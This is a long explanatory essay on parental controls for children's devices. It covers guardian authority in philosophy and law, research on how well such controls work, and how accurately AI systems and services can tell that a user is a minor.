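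Limits on AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, may distress users. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. Some users described comfort and a safe place to practise difficult conversations, while others described dependence and trouble at school. Users could feel guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers also cite earlier work in which users experienced a changed model or an outage as a disruption to a relationship.

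Namvarpour and colleagues looked for posts about attachment and distress and used software to guess which posters were teenagers, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common such reactions are. Most of the interruptions described in the posts have nothing to do with parents. But a parent who deletes a companion overnight could plausibly cause the same distress, and a teenager in that state might be especially keen to get it back. The researchers want companies to help users leave these relationships gradually. A parent could do something similar by agreeing on an end date with the teenager, unless the companion is doing harm that needs to stop immediately.

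### Setting limits and talking about them

Researchers use the term *mediation* for what parents do about their children's media use. The Digital Wellness Lab, a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, distinguishes restrictive mediation (rules that limit time or content) from active mediation (explaining and discussing what a child sees). Parents can also use media with their children. Among parents of children aged 5 to 11, 75% check which websites and apps the child uses, 72% use controls to limit time on devices, and 49% look at call records or messages.

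Most families mix these approaches, which makes them hard to compare. Where researchers have separated them, talking tends to do better than software. In an American study of maltreated adolescent girls, those whose parents took an active interest in their online safety saw less sexual content and received fewer sexual approaches, but control software alone had no such effect. Latvian researchers who followed children for a year found that technical controls predicted more compulsive internet use later, while consistent rules and a good relationship with parents were associated with less. They attributed the link between controls and compulsive use to overly strict parenting, but parents may also have installed controls because they already saw a problem coming.

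A restriction can come with an explanation. When a pupil using Safe Kids opens a game during a lesson, a message asks whether it is schoolwork and offers a way back or a reason for the block. After repeated attempts, the limits tighten until the pupil has talked to an adult. Nancy Willard, who has worked on online safety since the 1990s, told The Markup that children learn nothing from a block without a reason and are often tempted to get round it. Her argument is sensible, but Safe Kids had not yet sold its filter to a school, and The Markup reports no trial of whether the filter's messages change what pupils do.

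Leaving teenagers to limit themselves also has drawbacks. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that Mosseri admitted in court that fewer people than he had hoped used a feature introduced in 2021 to help teenagers regulate their time. A parent's limit at least starts out switched on, without relying on the teenager to enable it.

None of these studies compares restriction with active mediation at different ages, so any conclusion about age has to be inferred from separate findings. Parents use controls more with younger children, and the controls seem to work best when the child has some say in them. In interviews with the families of ten children aged two to six in South Korea and the United States, time settings worked better when parent and child had chosen them together, because the children found the rules easier to follow. The disappointing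 results on filters and sleep come almost entirely from children aged 11 and over, many of whom had their own phones and friends with phones. A seven-year-old with one tablet has fewer ways around a limit and is less able to judge the content it blocks, so technical controls may well do more good at that age, but the large studies did not include children that young.

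## When does a guardian's restriction deserve respect?

Weak evidence that parental controls work doesn't settle whether outsiders should leave them alone. Parents decide what a child eats and when she goes to bed, and few people ask them for proof that the decision helps. The usual view is that the decision was theirs to make. The argument behind that view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Minors lack some of the capacities they need to judge long-term risks.
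2. Someone else must therefore make some decisions for them.
3. A child's guardians are usually the best people to do so.
4. Outsiders should therefore not undo a guardian's reasonable decisions.

Most people would accept this argument for a four-year-old but hesitate to apply it to someone a week short of 18. Philosophers and judges have challenged its every step, and their objections help show where a guardian's authority ends.

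### Why children's choices carry less weight

David Archard writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* that children are generally less able than adults to process information in an orderly way, hold stable beliefs and appreciate the consequences of their options. He says they also find it harder to form consistent desires and act on them.

Howard Cohen argued in 1980 that children should have the same rights as adults. He accepted that children choose less well, but denied that this entitles adults to choose for them. An adult who is bad with money may hire a financial adviser and ignore the advice, and nobody may take over their bank account just because the adviser knows better. Cohen thought children should have the same kind of help and the same freedom to refuse it.

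In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Tamar Schapiro agrees that poor judgement alone can't justify overruling a child, at least for anyone who thinks adults have a right to make their own mistakes. She answers Cohen that children are not yet fully able to make choices that are *their own*, whether good or bad. She compares childhood to severe depression. If a depressed friend decides to quit a job she normally enjoys, someone who distracts her until the mood passes does not straightforwardly override her will, because the illness has taken over the capacities she would use to decide. A child isn't ill, but she is still building a settled point of view from which to accept or reject her impulses. A father therefore does his two-year-old no wrong when he refuses to let her wear thin pyjamas on a cold night, but his wife could rightly complain if he did the same to her.

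This argument is convincing for a toddler but much less so for a 16-year-old who has held the same religious views for three years. Schapiro wanted to justify the basic division between adults and children before drawing finer ones, so she leaves much of the difficulty about adolescents open. PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, adds in its summary of her argument, *what is a child*, that people do not acquire a unified, reflective self at the point where we ordinarily stop calling them children.

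Schapiro has also changed her mind about how authority passes to the child. In *What is a child?* (1999), she suggested that children gain authority over one area of life after another. By 2003 she thought that adults hold authority over children in general, and should grant particular freedoms as each child becomes able to use them well. On the earlier view, a 15-year-old who manages her friendships sensibly may already have the final say over them. On the later view, her parents still have the final say, but they would need a good reason to interfere.

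Even a justified restriction has a drawback. *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (Gheaus, 2015) traces the idea that children are unfinished adults back to Aristotle. Elsewhere Gheaus points out that small children already have desires and plans, and that adults are more likely to frustrate these when they have authority over the children. A guardian who is right to impose a limit still has reason to make it no tighter than necessary.

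### Who should decide

A child's inability to govern herself doesn't by itself justify adults governing her. Schapiro raises this objection against her own argument: if the child's impulses and the adult's orders are both outside forces, why prefer the adult's? She answers that adults must earn the preference by protecting the child's interests, helping her become able to govern herself, and basing their rules on principles she could one day adopt. A parent who explains that phones stay downstairs at night because everyone in the house needs sleep comes closer to this than one who says "because I said so".

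The case for leaving these decisions to guardians in particular rests mainly on what they know about the child, whom they have usually watched for years. They also live with the results of their decisions. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered whether doctors could give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. Lord Fraser, one of the judges, had no doubt that parents are the best judges of a child's welfare in the overwhelming majority of cases. A High Court judge repeated the point in a 2006 case about sexual health advice. Both judges were stating a presumption about most families rather than a research finding, and it leaves open what to do about the others.

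The judges in *Gillick* also discussed a family in which the presumption failed. In 1883 an English court upheld a father's right to restrict contact between his 17-year-old daughter and her mother, although nobody had alleged anything against the mother's character. Lord Fraser thought everyone would now condemn the restriction as unreasonable. The father probably knew his daughter far better than the court did, but that did not guarantee he would use his knowledge for her good.

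According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought children have some rights that adults hold in trust for them until they grow up. A baby can't yet use her right to walk where she likes, but someone who injured her legs would already have violated it. A trustee has to protect such rights from anyone who threatens them, including the child herself and her parents. A guardian may therefore stop a 12-year-old from publishing something that would follow her into adulthood, but may not cut her off from the education she will need to choose her own way of life.

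*No right to an open future* objects that this supposed right adds nothing. If keeping a child from school is wrong, it is wrong because it damages her interests or breaches a more familiar right, and talk of an open future only obscures that. The objection may be correct about the theory, but Feinberg's question still helps in judging a parental control. Missing an evening of games does no lasting damage to a child's options, whereas years without reliable health information might.

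Trusts also need someone to enforce them. Archard raises this problem for theories in which a representative exercises a child's rights on her behalf. The representative could be her parents or whoever would choose most nearly as she would, but it is hard to say what a child would choose if she had capacities she has never had. A third party must also be able to hold the representative to the task, and there may be no such person in a home most of the time.

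In their 2014 book *Family Values*, Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that children need a close relationship with particular adults who have real discretion in raising them, and that many adults have a strong interest in being a parent. Outsiders who kept reversing a parent's decisions would damage that relationship, which is valuable to both parent and child. But the argument supports only as much parental authority as the relationship and the child's interests require, not a general right to shape a child however the parent wishes.

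The conclusion still holds despite these objections, but it depends heavily on the word "reasonable". An outsider who reversed every decision he disagreed with would be taking over as the parent, while one who never interfered would have had to side with the father in 1883. Between those extremes, how much the outsider knows matters a great deal. A doctor can question a girl in private, and a teacher may have known the family for years. An AI system usually has only what one person has typed, so it has less ground than they do to overrule a guardian or to assume that the guardian is benign.

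### The case for adolescent autonomy

UNICEF's *Growing with Rights* (2026) distinguishes children's cognitive, physical, social, emotional and moral capacities, which develop at different rates and depend partly on the child's circumstances. A 14-year-old may understand how a scam works but be unable to end a friendship that makes her miserable. UNICEF concludes that age alone is never an adequate proxy for what a child can do, although it accepts that the law needs fixed ages for some purposes.

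Psychologists call thinking "cold" when a person is calm and unhurried, and "hot" when excitement, stress or other people put pressure on it. In a study published in 2019, Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Performance on tasks such as memory and verbal fluency reached adult levels at about 16. Psychosocial maturity, which includes impulse control and resistance to immediate rewards, did so only after 18. In an earlier experiment, Steinberg and Margo Gardner had people play a driving game either alone or with friends watching. Having friends there increased risk-taking more among adolescents than among adults.

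These are averages from artificial tasks, and the larger study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. It can't show how a particular 15-year-old will behave. But the pattern is a reason to trust adolescents more with some decisions than with others. A 16-year-old who has spent a week thinking about whether to talk to a counsellor is using capacities much like an adult's, but she may need help to leave a group chat at one in the morning when her friends are urging her to stay.

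The finding therefore gives some support to both sides. It suggests that teenagers can take a serious part in setting a rule at a calm moment, and that a limit set in advance might help them keep to a decision they would still endorse the next morning. A request to lift the limit probably deserves more attention if the teenager makes it at a calm time of day rather than in the middle of the night.

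People learn judgement by using it, which is another reason to give adolescents freedom. Schapiro quotes Kant's question of how to combine necessary restraint with a child's capacity to exercise free will, and she holds that adults must make it possible for children to govern themselves in the long run. UNICEF warns that overprotection can silence and disempower children, and that too little protection can expose them to harm.

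The argument from practice is strongest for decisions whose effects are small or reversible, because teenagers can learn from a mistake only if they can recover from it. A teenager who stays up late and is tired at school the next day can learn something about sleep without much harm. If she sends an intimate photograph to a stranger, she may not be able to undo the consequences, and a guardian needn't wait for her to learn from them.

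Privacy matters to adolescents apart from anything it teaches them. They use private conversations to confide in friends and work out what they think before sharing it. Someone who reads those conversations intrudes on them, even if nothing bad follows, and on their friends, who may not know that an adult is reading. A guardian may sometimes have a good enough reason to do this, but wanting to know everything is a weak one, because it would justify reading any teenager's messages at any time.

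### How the law divides authority

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) protects guidance by parents alongside rights that belong to the child. Five of its articles bear most directly on parental controls:

| Article | What governments agree to do | What this suggests for a parental control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Respect parents' right and duty to guide a child in keeping with the child's evolving capacities | Guardians have real authority, which should loosen as the child grows |
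| 12 | Let children who can form views express them, and give those views weight according to age and maturity | The child should have a say in the rule, though not necessarily the final one |
| 13 | Protect children's freedom to seek and receive information, with limits only where the law provides for them and they are necessary | Blocking information needs a reason |
| 16 | Protect children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and correspondence | Reading messages needs a stronger reason than curiosity |
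| 17 | Ensure access to varied sources, and encourage guidelines to protect children from harmful material | Filtering can be legitimate if useful material stays available |

In article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, "evolving capacities" means the understanding and competence that a child gradually acquires. The phrase lets the treaty cover both a toddler and a 17-year-old without giving them the same freedoms. Article 18 gives parents the main responsibility for a child's upbringing and makes the child's best interests their basic concern. But article 19 requires governments to protect children from violence and neglect by their parents.

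The Convention binds governments, so a teenager can't cancel her mother's content filter just by citing article 13. The United States, where many of the largest technology companies are based, has never ratified the treaty. Its articles are better evidence of what nearly every government has accepted as a fair balance than of what any household must do.

The treaty predates most children's use of the internet. *General comment No. 25* (2021), from the UN committee that monitors the treaty, the Committee on the Rights of the Child, advises governments on how it applies to the digital environment. The Committee had consulted 709 children in 28 countries. Some wanted more support in what they did online, especially where they found their parents punitive or too restrictive. The Committee asks governments to encourage parents to balance protection with a child's growing autonomy and to favour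 empathy and respect over prohibition or control.

It advises that filters should block harmful material but not otherwise restrict children's access to information. It also advises that any limit on a child's freedom of expression should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that adults should explain the reason for it in age-appropriate language.

The Committee's position on secret monitoring is less clear. It says nobody should conduct digital surveillance of children routinely, indiscriminately or without the knowledge of the child, or of a parent if the child is very young. But the Committee mentions commercial, educational and care settings later in that sentence, and its next paragraph sets a looser standard for parents, whose monitoring should be proportionate and in keeping with the child's evolving capacities. The text could mean that parents may never monitor in secret, or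 that they may do so in unusual cases. Routine secret monitoring of an older teenager is hard to defend on either reading.

The Committee is much plainer about access to help. It warns that careless monitoring may prevent a child from reaching a helpline or searching for sensitive information. It recognises that a child's privacy can be vital when a parent is the threat. It also holds that online counselling and preventive services should not need a parent's consent before a child uses them, and should meet high standards of privacy and child protection.

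Judges reached a similar compromise in *Gillick*. In 1980 the British government issued guidance allowing doctors, in exceptional cases, to prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents. Victoria Gillick wrote to her local health authority forbidding its staff to give her daughters contraceptive advice or treatment without her consent, then went to court to have the guidance declared unlawful. She lost at first, won in the Court of Appeal, and lost in the House of Lords.

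Lord Fraser held that parents' rights to control a child exist for the child's benefit, and are justified only as far as they help parents carry out their duties. He adopted an earlier judge's description of parental authority as a "dwindling right", which begins as control and ends as little more than advice. He thought it close to absurd to suggest that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set.

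Lord Fraser held that a doctor could give a girl contraceptive advice or treatment without her parents' consent only if she understood the advice and would neither tell her parents nor let the doctor tell them. She also had to be very likely to have sex with or without contraception, and her health had to be likely to suffer without help. Finally, her best interests had to require the doctor to act without her parents' consent. Lord Fraser expected professional discipline for doctors who treated this as a licence to disregard parents.

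Lord Scarman put more weight on the child's understanding. In his view, a parent's right to decide yields once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind on the matter. His standard was demanding enough that, for contraception, a girl had to understand the moral and family questions and the emotional and health risks, as well as the medical advice. The Court of Appeal had preferred a fixed age because it offered certainty. Lord Scarman replied that growing up is a continuous process and fixed limits would make the law artificial.

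*Gillick* concerned medical treatment and doesn't give a 15-year-old a legal right to an unlocked phone, but its reasoning applies to parental controls better than its result does. The judges asked what parental authority was for, what the particular child understood about the decision, and what would happen to her if nobody helped. They also trusted someone outside the family with a decision because that person was a doctor, who could assess the girl and would answer to a professional body for getting it wrong.

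### Testing a restriction

These arguments lead to four questions about a restriction's standing, meaning how much it deserves other people's respect.

**Is it for the child's benefit?** Lord Fraser held that parents have authority for the child's benefit, so a restriction should serve that purpose. The parent's motives can be mixed, such as setting a bedtime partly to have a quiet evening. But a restriction no longer deserves respect if its main use is to hide a parent's conduct, punish the other parent or keep the child dependent.

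**A restriction should fit the child's age and the risk.** Article 5 requires this, and the Committee insists that restrictions be proportionate. A guardian should consider how much the restriction covers, how long it lasts and whether something milder would do. The severity of the possible harm matters as well as its likelihood, so a small chance of serious exploitation can justify a stricter limit than a large chance of boredom.

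**Does the child know about the restriction and understand the reason for it?** The Committee wants adults to explain restrictions, and Schapiro wants children to be able to adopt the principles behind them. A child can't argue with a limit she doesn't know about. A very young child may not follow the explanation, but most children can understand a simple explanation well before they can judge whether it is right.

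**Can the child still reach help?** The child needs a way to contact a safe adult, an emergency service or a counsellor without going through the person she may be afraid of. Lord Scarman accepted that a doctor could act without a parent's knowledge in cases of emergency or parental neglect, and the Committee's exemption for counselling services serves a similar purpose.

Most of the considerations that decide whether a restriction deserves respect are matters of degree. A good reason can make up for a clumsy explanation, and a limit that is a year out of date may still deserve some patience. Cutting a child off from help is different because it removes the means of correcting every other mistake. A child whose bedtime is too early can complain to a grandparent or wait until she is older, but a child who is cut off from help may have nobody to tell, and if she is in danger, she may not be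 able to wait.

Even if a restriction deserves little respect, that doesn't give just anyone the right to remove it. A teacher may think a pupil's parents are far too strict, but she still has no right to unlock the pupil's phone. She could encourage the pupil to talk to them, or speak to them herself if the pupil agreed.

### A bedtime, a secret and a blocked helpline

Suppose a nine-year-old's tablet locks at eight in the evening because her parents want her to sleep. She knows about the lock, and she can wake them or use the house phone if something is wrong. The limit is mild and lasts until morning. Research on controls has established little, so it is uncertain whether the lock will make her sleep longer, but her parents are entitled to try it. Under the argument for guardian authority, an outsider who thinks half past eight more sensible should still leave the decision to her parents,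 because their choice is reasonable.

The same lock would deserve less respect if it were still there when she was 17, or if her father had set it to stop her from speaking to her mother in the evenings. The second change is more serious because the lock would no longer be for her benefit. Neither change would be visible in the setting itself, since the tablet locks at eight in every case.

Suppose a father secretly reads all of his 16-year-old son's messages. As a routine arrangement, this deserves little respect, even if he has a good purpose, such as protecting his son from drugs or from an adult who has been contacting children online. Reading everything is a very broad response to a general worry, and at 16 a boy reasons almost as well as an adult when he is calm. His friends lose their privacy too. Because the monitoring is secret, the son can't object or explain. The secrecy can also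 interfere with his getting help, since he may write to a counsellor without realising that his father will see it.

A specific danger could change that. If the father has found signs that an adult is pressing his son to meet, he may be justified in briefly reading those messages before he says anything, because a warning could lead the adult to delete the evidence. The intrusion would have a clear target and an end, and the father could tell his son about it afterwards. Someone who knew only that a father was reading his son's messages could not tell which of these situations applied.

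A guardian's block on abuse helplines doesn't deserve respect, whatever the child's age. No child benefits from being unable to report abuse, and a guardian who has done nothing wrong loses very little if the line stays open. A parent may not want a young child talking to strangers, and the Committee's answer is to hold such services to high standards rather than make children ask permission. A six-year-old may need an adult's help to use a helpline, but that adult needn't be the guardian who set the block.

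A parent who chose to block sexual content may well not know that the filter also blocks pages about sexual abuse. A child who needs such a page is cut off from help whether or not her parents intended it, so her claim to reach that help doesn't depend on proving their intent. But the claim doesn't extend to playing games after midnight or removing every other limit on the device.

### Where the positions still differ

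Lord Scarman, Lord Fraser and Cohen disagree most about an adolescent who understands a decision but makes it badly. Lord Scarman's reasoning would generally let her decide once she understands enough. Lord Fraser also asked whether acting without her parents served her best interests, which leaves an adult to judge the result. Cohen would side with her even if she understood the decision poorly. For example, a 15-year-old might know exactly what losing sleep does to her and still want to play games until 2 a.m. Lord Scarman was writing about medical treatment, but if his principle extended to bedtimes, her parents could only advise her to stop unless they could justify the limit by its effect on the household.

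People also disagree about whether parents have any claim of their own. Lord Fraser denied that parental rights exist for the parent's benefit, while Brighouse and Swift give some weight to an adult's interest in raising a child. The difference hardly matters for a bedtime, but it matters more when a family limits the internet for religious reasons and a teenager no longer shares the religion. Her parents may see the filter as part of a shared way of life, while she may see it as an attempt to stop her from leaving the religion.

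This argument is becoming more political. UNICEF, quoted by the education network EENET, reports that the United Nations has seen growing evidence of a pushback against children's rights and evolving capacities, in favour of stronger parental rights. Both sides can appeal to article 5 because it protects parents' guidance and ties that guidance to the child's development.

A parent can watch a particular child and loosen a rule when she seems ready, as Lord Scarman's reasoning favours. An institution dealing with thousands of strangers can't assess each child this way, so it tends to rely on fixed ages, even though UNICEF is probably right that age is a poor guide to what any one child can manage.

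## How well can an agent tell that it is dealing with a minor?

A rule for under-18s works only if a company can tell which of its users are under 18. An AI agent usually can't see the person typing, so it has to rely on *age signals*, meaning evidence such as a typed birth date, how the account is used or a remark about homework. *Age assurance* is the general term for ways of establishing someone's age.

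*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the four main approaches and rated each for how much assurance it gives, how much harm it causes and how willingly the public accepts it.

| Approach | What it relies on | Assurance | Side effects | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | An official document, or a body such as a bank that already knows the person | High | High | High |
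| Estimation | Face, voice or movement | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low |
| Inference | Behaviour on an account | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low |
| Parental control | Settings that a parent has chosen for a child's device | High, if a parent has set it up | Low | Medium |

The main side effects are lost privacy and the exclusion of people who can't pass a check. The ratings are the reviewers' own judgements, and at least one seems generous. The reviewers rate public acceptance of document checks as high, but cite a British poll in which only 37% of people were willing to prove their age to use social media.

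### What users say about themselves

Lueks and colleagues left typed birth dates out of the comparison because they involve no check. A typed birth date reveals little about a user, and a true one gives an exact age. But a child can enter an earlier one, and the false date then stays on the account for years. Many Australian children kept their social media accounts after the ban because they had entered false birth dates.

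Most errors are minors mistaken for adults, so an adult birth date is weak evidence of age. A stated age under 18 is strong evidence, because few adults have a reason to say they are 15.

Someone who writes "I'm 13" is probably a minor, though an adult might be joking, quoting a child or writing a story. Usually, the user won't mention age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which presents a child-safety benchmark, reports that many questions relevant to children contained no obvious sign that a child was asking. It also reports that hints of childhood in a question improved AI models' answers only about half as much as an instruction saying that the user was aged 7 to 11.

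*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could identify minors from hints alone. The researchers generated 8,328 conversations in Chinese about personal troubles and studying. To make the adults hard to tell from minors, they gave them university courses, professional exams and worries like a teenager's. Nobody in the test conversations stated an age or a school year.

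An ordinary AI model identified 88% of the minors, and 83% of the speakers it labelled as minors were minors. When the researchers added rules and reference cases and required the model to support each clue with words from the conversation, those figures rose to 90% and 94%. Fifty adults who read a harder set of 40 conversations were right 73% of the time overall and 55% of the time on the most ambiguous ones.

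Software generated the conversations, so the hints about age may have been clearer than those a real child would give. Half of the speakers in the test were minors, a much higher share than on most services.

Requests about parental controls are particularly difficult because a system has to work out whom each clue describes. A mother might write that her son has a maths test tomorrow and that his tablet locks at nine. The clues about school, bedtime and parental controls all describe her son. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to ignore quotations, memories of school and clues about other people.

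Looking for such clues means profiling users, including adults who never agreed to it. Zhang and colleagues wanted the analysis to run only when a request gave a reason for it, and they warned against basing high-stakes automated decisions on the result alone. When a conversation contained too little evidence, their system labelled the speaker an adult by default, which they note does not verify that the speaker is an adult.

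Young children often talk to AI systems instead of typing, and a voice contains clues to age that text lacks. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, gave recordings of American children aged about 5 to 11 to three AI models that process sound directly. The models classified the speaker as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the type of recording. Transcripts could be much less informative. Given only transcripts of 8- to 11-year-olds, two of the models each classified more than half of the children as over 13.

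Repeated attempts make a modest error rate more serious. One model was wrong in 6.1% of its answers about recordings with background noise. The researchers asked it about each child 27 times, and for 68% of the children it answered at least once that the child was over 13. A service that lets children retry an age check would have the same problem.

Stewart and colleagues also ran into two faults that were unrelated to the children's voices and produced no warning. A software library garbled one set of recordings, and the model confidently estimated an average age of 37 for children who were 5 to 10. OpenAI retired another model partway through the study, and its replacement refused every question about whether a speaker was over 13 or over 18. If a product treated each refusal as a sign of a child, the replacement would seem to make no mistakes, but if it treated each refusal as a sign of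 an adult, every child would pass.

All the speakers were under 13, so the study can't show how often these models mistake adults for children. Newer models may do better, but they would still depend on the software around them.

### Predicting age from an account

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model predicts age from how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the owner's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists the general topics the user discusses as another signal. The prediction can override the birth date given at sign-up. It can also change, so an account may move from the adult version to ChatGPT for Teens, the version for 13- to 17-year-olds.

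In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 experience whenever it lacked confidence or information about a user's age. The launch post was vaguer, promising "a safer experience" in such cases.

Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfies and IDs within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an age prediction. The trade publication Biometric Update complained that OpenAI had described the process as a fast and simple identity check without plainly calling it biometric.

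OpenAI stops predicting an account owner's age once the owner has verified it. This spares adults further profiling, but it also prevents age prediction from detecting a child who later takes over the account.

ChatGPT's age-detection system has misclassified both minors and adults. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had classed about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week, so at that rate it would have missed about 12 million of them. OpenAI may have improved the system since then. It has also put adults in the teen version, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who felt that correcting the mistake would invade their privacy. Such complaints don't measure what share of adults the system misclassifies.

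Inferring age from behaviour requires no action from users, but it does require a good deal of information about them. Lueks and colleagues worry that it gives companies a reason to collect more data and makes surveillance seem normal. In an Australian survey they cite, only about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracked their activity to guess their age. The method is also weakest in a user's first days, because a new account has no history to judge by.

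The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested OpenAI's system and published the results in October 2026. According to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), testers spent a week using accounts registered to adults. They sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested a teenager was writing, with mentions of puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version.

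Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* eventually told ChatGPT repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in a reply about how differently 13-year-olds can develop, but the accounts remained in the adult version. The assessment concludes that teenagers who register as adults may never receive the teen protections.

OpenAI disputes the Institute's interpretation. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company says it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. OpenAI says users get some added content protections until then, though weaker ones than in the teen version.

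The testing lasted a week, which is within that two-week period, so it can't show that the accounts would never have switched. The testers may also have resembled adults in ways the system considers, such as the hours when they were active. Still, a user who says she is 13 could apparently spend at least a week in the adult version, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to default to the under-18 experience when unsure. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, so its funding doesn't suggest an obvious bias against OpenAI.

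OpenAI has reason to be cautious about reclassifying an account based on one remark, because the change affects everything the user does afterwards. Adjusting a single answer requires less caution. In the Institute's test, the account was labelled as an adult's, but the model had just read that the user was 13. An agent in that position would have better evidence of the user's age in the conversation than in the label.

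### Signals from devices and parents

A phone or computer can pass an age signal to the apps and websites used on it. Someone enters or proves the user's age once, usually when setting up the device, and the operating system stores the result. An app can then be told, for example, whether the user is over 18 without seeing a birth date or a document. Lueks and colleagues consider this good for privacy when the device itself checks the age, because the device probably already holds the information.

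The service has to rely on what the device reports, though, and the signal describes the registered user, who may not be the person using the device. An agent receives an adult's signal if a ten-year-old borrows her father's laptop, and a child's signal if he changes the settings on her tablet. Mistaking a parent for a child could be common with parental controls, since a parent may well have to fix them on the child's device.

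A linked parent account is more informative because it suggests both that the user is a minor and that a particular adult has taken responsibility for the account. Fried reports that a new link in ChatGPT can take several hours to become active.

The link doesn't prove that the adult is the teenager's parent. To prove that, Lueks and colleagues explain, a service would have to identify the child, find out who the legal guardians are and confirm that one of them is present. In many countries, official documents rarely record the relationship between a child and their guardians.

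An agent can't conclude much from the absence of a link, because many families never set one up. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which only about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's phones. In another survey they cite, 60% of parents who used no controls said they trusted their children to make good decisions.

Linking accounts also reduces privacy because the company learns how two of its users are related, although OpenAI says that parents can't read a linked teenager's conversations.

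### Faces and documents

A face check estimates age from a photograph or short video. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested such software on 283,515 images. The software classified 5.67% of the under-18s as adults and 2.35% of the adults as under 18. When it left the closest cases undecided, it misclassified about 2% of minors and less than 1% of adults.

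Those rates cover people of all ages, including many far from 18. Errors are more common close to the threshold, where most disputes about a teenager's age arise. Lueks and colleagues cite tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which even the best programs of 2024 misjudged teenagers' ages by three to five years on average. They also warn that accuracy can vary with gender and skin colour. Companies may promise to delete the images, but users usually cannot confirm that they do.

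Official documents are much more accurate, but many people don't have them. In the United States, an estimated 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds and 11% of adults lack a driver's licence or similar photo ID. A user who can't produce a document might be a 16-year-old or an adult who doesn't drive.

Whoever checks a document may also learn the person's name and document number, and often receives a photograph of their face. Lueks and colleagues favour digital credentials that use cryptography to prove that someone is over 18 while hiding everything else. The best versions also stop the issuer from learning where a person uses the credential and websites from recognising a returning visitor. These systems are still complicated to build and adopt.

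### The upper bound on any age check

More accurate software can't remove every error, because people can get round a check without fooling it. Lueks and colleagues argue that these workarounds limit how effective age assurance can be. A user can disguise their location to avoid a country's rules. An adult can also pass a check on a child's behalf, or set up a device or account and hand it over.

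Suppose a fifth of the minors on a service use accounts on which an adult has passed the age check. The service would treat that fifth as adults even if the check never misjudged a face or a document. The problem is worst when a service checks once and stores the result. Continuous inference is less accurate than a one-off document check, but it might detect that an account's new user behaves differently.

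Lueks and colleagues argue that people can get round strict and mild checks alike, so they prefer the methods that do less damage to privacy. They rank parental controls first, then checks that a device performs itself, then digital credentials. They probably overstate how similar the methods are, since some children who try to pass an age check fail. But they may be right to prefer milder checks for most purposes, because strict ones burden every honest user.

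If parental controls are one of the better signs that a device belongs to a child, an AI agent that removes them also removes evidence that other services might have used to protect the child.

### What the request itself reveals

How much an agent can learn from an age signal depends on what share of the people being checked are minors. A hypothetical classifier flags 70% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults. The figures below show the results if it checks 1,000 people from each of three groups.

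| Group of 1,000 people | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Minors among those flagged | Minors among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, if 5% are minors | 35 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 27% | 2% |
| People asking to remove a parental control, if 30% are minors | 210 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 75% | 13% |
| People asking to remove a parental control, if 60% are minors | 420 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 91% | 33% |

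The classifier flags 130 users, of whom only 35 are minors. It wrongly flags just one adult in ten, but there are so many adults that these errors outnumber the minors it finds. The best system in Zhang and colleagues' study wrongly flagged about 6% of adults, so on a service where 5% of users were minors, most of the people it flagged would be adults.

The same classifier's flags are much more reliable when it is used on people who want to remove a parental control. If 60% of those people are minors, then 420 of the 460 people it flags are minors, or 91%. The request is evidence of age because parental controls usually restrict minors. Namvarpour and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to find teenagers' posts on Reddit. They told an AI model to count parental or guardian control among the strong clues, along with direct statements of age and mentions of middle or high school.

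The people whom the classifier does not flag are a greater worry. When 60% of those asking are minors, a third of unflagged people are minors, and an agent that helped all of them would help 180 minors and 360 adults. Among ordinary users, only about 2% of unflagged people are minors, so a missing flag is much more reassuring for them than for people who ask to have a control removed.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of these requests that come from minors. If minors make up 5% of users, they would have to be nearly 30 times as likely as adults to make such a request to account for 60% of the people asking. That is a strong assumption for a service that many parents use. To account for 30%, minors would have to be about eight times as likely to ask, which seems easier to believe.

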